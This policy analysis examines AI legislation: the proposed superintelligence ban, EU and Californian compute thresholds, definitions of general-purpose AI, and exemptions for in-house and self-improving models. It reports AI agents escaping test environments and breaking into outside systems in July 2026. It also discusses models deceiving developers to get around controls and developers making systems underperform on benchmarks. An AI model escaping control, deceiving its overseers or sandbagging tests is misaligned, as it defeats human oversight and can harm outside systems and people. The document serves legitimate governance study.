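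The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes another proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government track these capabilities as they develop but would not forbid anything. The bill has a Republican co-leader, Representative Pat Harrigan, and responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would supply the measurements that a workable ban needs, but it would not slow anyone down in the meantime.

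### Acting before the system exists

Most laws can still work after an accident. If a company sells a dangerous car, regulators can recall it, courts can compensate the victims, and the penalties can deter other companies. But if an AI system had disempowered humanity, no regulator or court would have the power to act, so a law against such a system has to work before anyone builds it.

A ban may also have to stop development some way short of the target. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a company that promised to stop just below superintelligence might overshoot. This is the best argument for the precursor list. Lawmakers similarly forbid people to possess certain nuclear materials without a licence, even if nobody has assembled a bomb.

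Self-improvement would shorten the time available to legislate. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed the Act. If a government began work on a law only when AI was clearly improving itself, several generations of models might appear before the law took effect. The National Science and Technology Council could set long-term worries aside more easily in 2016, when experts expected general AI to be decades away. That forecast is much less reassuring now that AI contributes to research on its successors.

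The sponsors also argue that companies will not stop on their own. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes commitments by Meta and OpenAI to halt development, and by Anthropic to pause or delay it, if their technology outran their safeguards. It adds that none of them has taken "meaningful steps" to honor these commitments, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped in July. The companies would dispute the claim that they have taken no meaningful steps. But even if one developer wanted to keep its promise, its rivals would carry on, whereas a law would stop all the American companies together.

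Some people inside the industry find this argument persuasive. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Connor Leahy, a researcher who has long campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI, discusses on the Modern CTO Podcast why it may be safest to ban superintelligence instead of pretending to understand it.

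The argument for a ban is that wrongly banning superintelligence would do less harm than wrongly permitting it, which can be true even if disaster is unlikely. If the technology would have been safe, a ban deprives people of its benefits until Congress repeals it, whereas Congress could not undo a decision to permit superintelligence that proved uncontrollable. Critics reply that a mistaken ban would do more harm than its sponsors admit.

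### Liability, lost benefits and development abroad

Uncertain criminal liability is the most specific objection to the Sanders–Casar bill. Recklessness usually means ignoring a substantial risk that one knows about. Anybody who works in AI in late 2026 has read that models can hack, deceive and speed up research, so a prosecutor could fairly easily show that a defendant knew the risk. Because the bill also bans possession and funding, a student who keeps a downloaded model on a laptop could be liable, and so could a pension fund that invests in the model's developer. Prosecutors would probably ignore the student, but careful developers might quit rather than depend on a prosecutor's restraint, leaving the work to those who worry least about the law.

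Congress could fix much of this while keeping the ban by limiting prison sentences to people who continue after the new department has formally classified a system as forbidden. The department would then rule on doubtful cases before they went to trial. Enforcement would be somewhat slower, because a company could legally continue until the department acted, unless the law also let officials order it to stop while they decided.

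A ban would also delay useful work. Researchers increasingly apply the general models above 10^25 operations to medicine and engineering, so the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for depend partly on the systems he would pause. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the department is fully staffed. A later Congress could therefore prolong it for years by underfunding the department, without voting to extend it.

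If Schlangen is right about the precursor traits, the losses would begin with products already in use. A pause on development would let a hospital keep the model it has, but a ban on possessing and deploying systems with a listed trait could take that model away. The argument about irreversible harm gives very little support for removing it, since a model that has been in hospitals for a year can still be recalled.

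Redrafting can less easily address development abroad. An American law would not stop a laboratory in China, and Roll Call reports that people in the technology industry and elsewhere have objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

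Supporters can answer that nobody wins a race to build something its builder cannot control. This is sound if superintelligence is uncontrollable, but a rival may not believe that, or may think it can manage the risk. The sponsors would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, which might slow foreign developers who depend on American chips. Trump also claimed that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, it could pause for a while and still be ahead during negotiations, though its lead would shrink with every month that China did not agree.

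## Can the line between narrow and general AI be drawn precisely enough to apply?

Officials need a test to determine which systems an exclusion, special duty or ban covers, and they would need one for Ball and Ramakrishnan's law about companies too. A test is usable if a developer and a regulator applying it separately would reach the same answer, preferably before the developer has paid for the training. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, has a similar aim. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a state department reviewing the law's definitions to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

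### Four tests of generality

In June 2023, while EU legislators were still negotiating a definition, Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to recognise a general system: the number of tasks it can do, how well it does them, how easily it takes on new ones, and whether it gains unplanned abilities as it grows.

The simplest test is to count tasks. One proposal would have the EU publish an official list and treat a system as general if it could do about ten of the tasks on it. The result depends on how finely the list divides work. O*NET, an American database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements but also sorts work into about 300 broader activities. Its longer list separates "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, so one skill can count twice. A program that translates between 20 languages does one task on a coarse list and 380 on a list that counts every pair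 of languages in each direction. Somebody would also have to keep adding tasks as new products appeared.

Regulators who count the tasks a system can do would also have to measure how well it does them. A phone's autocomplete could in principle write a whole report, but the report would be terrible. Performance tests use benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring method, and regulators would choose a pass mark. That choice is hard to justify, because a system can score well on accuracy and badly on fairness, and many benchmarks measure something other than what a law is meant to regulate. Developers also have a reason to make their systems score badly, and a low score doesn't show whether a system is weak or was made to underperform.

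To test adaptability, an evaluator gives the system a task it was not built for, with few examples or none. A language model often passes, while a face-recognition program fails because it can do nothing with a contract. The test is good at exposing general systems that companies sell as narrow ones. The game AI Dungeon used OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found prompts that gave them access to the model's other abilities. It is hard to decide how much help the test should allow. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can also adapt a task-specific model to a related task with a small amount of new data, though rebuilding the model is usually easier. Adaptability is therefore a matter of degree. The test could also miss a system that already does hundreds of tasks but is slow to learn another.

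Researchers test for emergent abilities by training the same design at several sizes. An ability is emergent if the small versions lack it and a large one has it. Uuk and colleagues cite more than 100 examples in language models, including causal judgment and modified arithmetic. But nobody can run this test before the large model exists, and a model without any known emergent ability may still be general.

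The scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time. It will get the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. If its accuracy rises to 95% per digit, it will get the whole answer right about 60% of the time. Its accuracy per digit has less than doubled, but a test that accepts only perfect answers would show an ability appearing from almost nothing.

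Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general if it passes an agreed threshold on any one test, although they think the tests work best together. Their rule makes it harder for a developer to avoid that label by failing one test on purpose. It is also more likely to cover narrow systems by mistake, since an image classifier that quickly learned to recognise new objects might pass on adaptability alone.

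The final AI Act mostly combines the first two ideas. A general-purpose model must be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act sets neither a number of tasks nor a minimum level of performance. When the European Commission explained this to companies, it decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and chose a measure that was easier to count.

### Counting the computation used in training

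According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer can estimate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For many large language models, the formula is:

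training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

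Even this calculation is inexact, because the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true number could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while a reported 1.2 × 10^25 could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24, which is below it.

Developers can also calculate the number of operations from chip time, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed used. In one of the Commission's examples, a chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

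The Commission chose 10^23 operations because developers typically use about that many to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, and a recital of the Act treats such models as general. But the threshold corresponds only loosely to parameter count. Among the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, while one with 600 million is above it at 1.3 × 10^23.

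For this reason the Commission treats the compute threshold as a starting point. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality. Most developers can get a quick answer from the threshold, but the difficult cases depend on terms the Act does not define.

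### One model under several thresholds

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised that figure from $100 million and removed smaller foundation models from the bill to address opponents' objections.

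New York's RAISE Act began as A6453-B, the bill whose definition of AI did not match the duties it imposed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 replaced most of the act's definitions with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A 2026 decree under South Korea's AI law also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with conditions about how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people.

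| Rule | Trigger | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10^23, and generates language, or images or video from text | Probably has the basic duties |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Presumed to have the additional duties |
| EU, modified model | Modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute | Modifier probably has duties for its changes |
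| California, frontier model | More than 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; more for large developers |
| New York, frontier model | More than 10^26 | Similar to California, with faster incident reports |
| South Korea | 10^26, plus other conditions | Risk management |

A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than half of California's frontier-model threshold. If the developer sells it in Europe, it must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for systemic risk. In California the same model is not a frontier model, so SB 53 requires nothing for it even if the developer earns billions. But California also counts later training, so another 6 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, would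 bring the total to 1.08 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

In both states, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a plan for catastrophic risks. It might not face a fine in New York, because the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mentions only violations by large developers.

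The thresholds also have different legal effects. In California, a model below 10^26 is outside the law whatever it can do. In the EU, a provider above 10^25 can try to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The provider has to supply the evidence, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the systemic-risk group. The EU's method is less certain than California's, but it lets officials correct the classification when the threshold gets a model wrong.

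### Whose model is it after somebody changes it?

A company that modifies another developer's model can become a provider under EU law. The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model that used 9 × 10^24 operations, that means 3 × 10^24, or training on a further 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission acknowledges that few companies come near this. It first proposed a much lower threshold of a third of 10^22 operations for every model, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

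If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, and the model is not in the systemic-risk group, the threshold drops to a third of 10^23, which is 90 times lower in this example. A supplier that keeps its training figures secret can therefore give its customers duties they would not otherwise have.

SB 53 is less clear. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 9.9 × 10^25. The total passes 10^26, so the result looks like a frontier model. But the law applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and this company supplied only about 2% of it. A court could decide either way. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. In the EU, the company would be far below the one-third threshold.

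### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied before a model is fully trained. Developers reserve their chips before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. The EU requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before they finish training it. None of the four tests of generality can be used that early. A university with a small model can also quickly establish that it falls below the threshold, without paying for an evaluation.

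*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also calls compute indicative of a model's capabilities and risks, and argues that a compute threshold removes the need to measure a model again after every round of fine-tuning. Compute has no obvious rival as a way to decide which models officials should examine more closely. Even Wang and colleagues, who object to most technical triggers, accept that it is easy to define and measure. But three developments have made it a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

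Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halves each year, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations now will take 7.5 × 10^24 in four years, below both the California and EU lines. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best released reasoning model on many tests. The model R1 was built on took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its main training run, a third of the EU's systemic-risk line. This estimate is based on the roughly 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens it was trained on.

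The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when *Training Compute Thresholds* appeared. At that rate, the leading developers go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. A fixed compute threshold can therefore come to cover models that are no longer advanced, while missing advanced models that need less compute.

In distillation, a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Suppose the large model has a trillion parameters and took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. It generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on that text.

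Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Under the EU guidelines, the developer must also count the 4 × 10^24 operations the large model used to write the text, unless the text is public. The developer does not have to count the large model's training. The total is 4.6 × 10^24, less than half of the systemic-risk threshold, although the small model may have acquired much of a frontier model's ability.

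New York's original RAISE Act addressed this by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At $2.50 an hour for the Commission's example chip, the work described above would cost about $6.5 million, so the law would probably have covered it. The March amendments removed this rule to match California's law. The $5 million threshold would have needed revising as chips became cheaper, but removing the rule left the states with no rule for distilled models.

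Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If the user lets it write a million tokens of reasoning first, it uses 1,000 times as much compute and may solve much harder problems, but its training total stays the same. Uuk and colleagues cite an early example that needed very little extra compute, in which researchers improved language models' results by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

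These are strong objections to using compute to define general or dangerous AI. They are weaker objections to using it to choose which developers must test their models and show officials the results, as long as officials can also apply the rules to a capable model below the threshold. EU officials have that power, but California's do not. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it will keep looking for alternatives. Its science service published a collection of outside studies on the subject, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

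### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Most governments have not adopted a numerical threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries and territories that have no developer of the most advanced models, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It therefore excludes the United States and China.

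Five researchers searched official sources up to 30 July 2026, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such systems. They recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, and noted where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

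The search found 101 documents, from statutes to strategies. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 20 binding documents, five defined general-purpose AI or something like it: the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI law and its decree, an Australian online-safety standard and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Nearly half of the non-binding documents contained a definition. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments are most precise in non-binding documents, where precision matters least.

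That conclusion is somewhat harsh on the 15 laws. Some, such as Brazil's electoral rules on synthetic campaign material, target a particular harm and apply to the people who distribute the material. A court can enforce such a rule without knowing how general the software was. A missing definition matters much more in a law that puts duties on the developers of general models, and the study found no such economy-wide law in force outside the EU and South Korea.

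The definitions often describe something other than generality. Of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues collected, more than two-thirds did not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. The most common feature, training on large amounts of unlabelled data, appeared in 22. Eighteen had none of the six features the researchers checked for, because they defined generative AI by the content it produces. Under such a definition, a program that only draws cats would count, but a system that can run a factory, a port and a farm might not if it produces instructions for machines instead of text or pictures.

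The documents also differ in what they define. Half of the definitions describe a model and four describe a complete system. Most of the rest don't specify which, so a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know whether a rule applies to it. In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions that have a definition, a company can only compare its product with a written description. The other two, the EU and South Korea, add a capability threshold and a power to designate models.

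The study's percentages do not describe the world as a whole, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately. They also built their six features partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU's definitions included all six.

### Three texts and three systems

Vague definitions can still work if most real systems are far from the line. The table applies three texts to a chess engine, a model that predicts protein shapes, and a current general-purpose assistant.

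| System | Exclusion in Vought's 2020 draft | EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Not excluded | Not general-purpose | Not a foundation model |
| Protein-structure model | Not excluded | Probably not general-purpose | Probably not a foundation model |
| General-purpose assistant | Excluded, if one property of strong AI is enough | Its underlying model is general-purpose | Built on a foundation model, which is a frontier model above 10^26 operations |

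The chess engine is easy to classify as narrow. It plays far better than any person and may have improved by playing against itself, but it has not improved its "general cognitive abilities", as Vought's wording requires. The European Commission gives a chess model as an example of a model outside the Act's definition, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

The Commission does not discuss protein models, but it excludes models trained only to simulate weather or physical systems, and predicting a protein's shape is a similar task. Under SB 53, a developer might have to admit that a database of known proteins is a broad data set, but the model would still fail the requirement of generality of output because it produces only structures.

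The assistant gives the oddest result because Vought's exclusion of "theoretical" AI, read literally, would now cover some of the most widely used AI products. The assistant's model easily meets the EU definition. Under SB 53, it is clearly a foundation model, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it is a frontier model, because many developers do not publish how much compute they use.

A harder case is a general language model that a laboratory has fine-tuned until it is good only at predicting protein structures. Wang and colleagues would still call it general-purpose, because it relies on the broad internal representation it learned before the fine-tuning. The Commission would ask whether it can still do a wide range of tasks competently, so somebody would have to test which of its other abilities remain. Two models that make identical predictions could have a different legal status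 because only one was built from a general language model.

Overall, the line is precise enough for reporting duties but not for criminal penalties.

### When a contract depends on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had to make the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) binding because their business depended on it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only pre-AGI technology. The test was OpenAI's own definition, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had met it.

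That wording is ambiguous, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most tasks or most wages. OpenAI also had the power to declare AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so, since a declaration would have let it keep its most valuable technology from its largest investor.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can measure profits, but profits are a poor measure of generality. OpenAI might meet this test with a narrow system that discovered several very successful drugs, or fail to meet it with a general system that it gave away.

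OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached, by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

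A further amendment in April 2026 separated the payments from AGI as well. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps its licence, now non-exclusive, until 2032. The companies had tried a verbal definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on dates for the payments and the main licence. Lawmakers could copy the panel, but dates would be of little use to them because they want duties to begin when a system becomes capable enough, and nobody knows when that will be.

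## Do exemptions leave self-improving and in-house systems without rules?

A duty that begins when a model becomes capable enough may still not apply to a developer that never releases the model. Suppose a laboratory with offices in San Francisco and Dublin trains a general language model with 3 × 10^26 operations, above both the EU's and California's compute thresholds. The laboratory doesn't sell the model, but its engineers use it as an agent to write training code, design experiments and select data for a successor, which the laboratory plans to sell a year later.

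Developers already delegate some of their work to AI and keep models in-house before releasing them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, because they delegate a growing share of the work to AI. No system can yet design and build its own successor alone. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised May 2026), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. It also cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best models inside companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

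### Is an in-house model on the EU market?

The AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union", so on a quick reading the Act covers a laboratory's in-house agent but not the model inside it. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

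The difference matters because the Act's useful duties here apply to models. AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses, so very few duties apply to a system that does it. The model's provider has the duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Pistillo argues that the Act probably covers the model anyway. A model needs tools, instructions and access to computers before it can do research, and once it has them it is part of an AI system. When the Dublin engineers start using that system, the laboratory puts it into service in the EU. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market, and the model duties then apply.

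But the laboratory could use the same recital in its defence. It says the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses only in-house, for work "not essential for providing a product or a service", if people's rights are unaffected. A regulator could say that building the successor is essential, since the successor is the product. The laboratory could answer that its customers never use the in-house model, and that "essential" describes something like a model that processes their orders. Pistillo mentions this passage only in a footnote, but the whole case could depend on it. The laboratory could also challenge the recital's sentence that brings the model under the law, because EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, not to override them.

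A broader argument is that a company places a model on the market simply by using it in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines partly support this, since they list use for internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo doubts the argument because it leaves almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. On the other hand, if the Act did not cover in-house general-purpose models or the systems built on them, it would apply to a company's weaker in-house systems but not to its most capable ones.

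If the laboratory closed its Dublin office, the case for covering the model would be much weaker, because nobody would be using it in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it might still apply if the San Francisco office sent the agent's research results to European colleagues. However, that rule covers the system, to which few duties apply, and does not mention the model.

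### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The laboratory could say that designing experiments is scientific research. Pistillo gives two reasons why this argument should usually fail. First, if staff also use the model for legal or office work, research is not its sole purpose. Second, Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until somebody puts the resulting system into service.

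The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to deceive researchers so they can study deception in a closed environment is scientific research, while looking for a way to use the chips that train the next model more efficiently is product-oriented research.

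Pistillo acknowledges a weakness in this analogy, which is that science can be done on a very large scale. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, is not a product, but it is far larger than laboratory scale. The laboratory's lawyers would probably prefer an analogy with EU data-protection law, which interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose alone is not a reliable test either, because a training method that begins as pure research may become the basis of the next product.

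Lawyers also disagree about the word "or" in Article 2(6), which exempts "AI systems or AI models". Suppose the laboratory uses a model for several purposes and builds an agent around it solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests that the agent might qualify even though the model does not, but another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view. If Pistillo is right, a developer could gain the exemption partly through how it packages a model.

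Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Unlike Article 2(6), which concerns research done by a system, it concerns research on the system itself. The successor is therefore exempt while the laboratory trains it, but the in-house model that helps with the training may already be in service. It is hard to say when that service began. During the later stages of training Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic let its staff provisionally use several versions. A developer could call this testing, but a regulator could reply that the staff were relying on the model for ordinary work.

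### What the code of practice adds

The EU's voluntary code of practice covers in-house use more explicitly than the Act does. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and to outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider it in their assessments. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

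These commitments apply to models the Act covers, so if the laboratory won its argument about Recital 97, it would not have to report on the in-house model. The AI Office might still learn about that model from the report on its successor, but only in outline and only after the in-house model had done much of its work.

The rules differ for a model that the laboratory intends to sell later, because the code requires signatories to assess a covered model's systemic risks throughout its life, including before release. A laboratory could therefore reduce its duties by deciding never to sell a model, even though the model would be just as dangerous in-house.

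### California's duties for internal use

SB 53 avoids the dispute about markets because it applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, even if no one else ever uses it. A large developer must publish a plan that covers "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and programs overseeing it. The plan must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively" in-house.

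The developer then has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. So if the laboratory has annual revenue above $500 million, California officials will hear about the in-house model even if the AI Office never does.

But the law does not let them order the laboratory to stop using a model. The laboratory chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. If the laboratory fails to follow its published plan, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The public learns less, because a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

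The definition of catastrophic risk is another limit. It requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be on a list that includes help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control. Faster AI research is not on the list. If the agent doubled the speed of the laboratory's research, the laboratory would have to consider whether this made an escape more likely, but it would not have to report the speedup.

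| What the laboratory does | EU AI Act | SB 53, if the laboratory is a large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model in Dublin to build a successor for sale | Probably covered, but open to dispute | Internal-use duties |
| Uses it only in San Francisco and shares nothing with Europe | Probably not covered | Internal-use duties |
| Trains a small deceptive model solely to study deception | Exempt as scientific research | No separate duties if training stays below 10^26 operations |
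| Sells the in-house model in both places | Covered | Internal-use duties and a transparency report |

A start-up with less revenue would have no internal-use duties in California, even if it trained the same model.

### Learning after release

Regulators already have a method for products that keep learning after release. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether it complies before selling it, and repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". If every update to a learning system counted as one, the provider would have to reassess the system constantly. Article 43(4) therefore does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

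The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar for medical devices, under a power that Congress gave it in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might propose to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals, test each version on the same 5,000 images, and release a version only if it finds at least 95% of the fractures without raising more false alarms. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

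This works because the program has one task, so the manufacturer knows what sort of change to expect and which test would reveal a bad one. The provider of a system that alters its general abilities knows neither. A coding agent that practises on harder software problems may also become better at breaking into computers, and if the provider did not expect this, the plan would include no test for it. The provider could write that the agent "may improve at any task", but then the regulator would be approving changes that nobody had examined. An FDA plan must also keep the device within its intended use, and a general model has no single intended use.

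Both methods also start from a product that somebody has assessed for sale. A general-purpose model does not go through the AI Act's assessment for high-risk systems, and the laboratory's in-house model might never become a product. If that model improves AI by designing a successor, there is no modification to approve in advance, because the successor is a new model and the old one is unchanged.

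### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published accounts of agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month.

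Agents may misbehave less often in ordinary work than they did in these tests, which recorded nineteen events in ten runs, because evaluators give models difficult tasks and look for the worst they can do. But the events weaken the usual reason for exempting activity before release, which is that an experiment inside a laboratory cannot hurt anybody outside it. Pistillo suggests that controlled conditions may explain why the EU regulates scientific work with chemicals lightly. If an agent can reach the internet from its test environment, the conditions are not controlled in that sense.

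Lawmakers would do better to make the exemption depend on containment than to regulate testing as strictly as release. The public knows about these events because evaluators were looking for dangerous behaviour, and a developer that needed a licence for every test would run fewer tests. Under a containment rule, a team that tests an agent on a closed network would remain exempt, while a team that connects it to the internet would have to monitor it, be able to stop it and report any escape.

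Article 2(8) of the AI Act already contains part of this idea, because its exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a simulation was not meant to reach a real environment. A rule written only for developers would also not have covered many of the July events, because a government institute was running the tests.

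California's reporting duty is also poorly suited to an escape that injures nobody. Most of SB 53's critical safety incidents involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. A developer might therefore have to report an agent that concealed a break-in during a hacking test, since the test was not designed to elicit deception, but probably would not have to report one that broke in openly. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

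### How far do other laws reach?

A laboratory that is exempt from a narrow AI law must still obey other laws. If its agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can call the police or sue. Three kinds of law are the most likely to help, but each would cover only part of the problem.

Computer-misuse law works well against deliberate attacks, but much less well against break-ins that nobody intended. An engineer who tells an agent to break into a competitor's network commits a crime, just as if she had typed the commands herself. But the main offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, and its developer may not have known about the break-in until afterwards. Prosecutors would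 have a stronger case against a developer that saw an agent attacking outsiders and let it continue.

Negligence law does not require intent. The hospital would have to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused its loss. The July incidents made the first two points easier to prove, because developers can no longer say that an escape was unforeseeable. But American courts often refuse compensation for financial losses without injury or property damage, such as income the hospital lost while its booking system was down. The hospital would also have to find out whose agent caused the outage.

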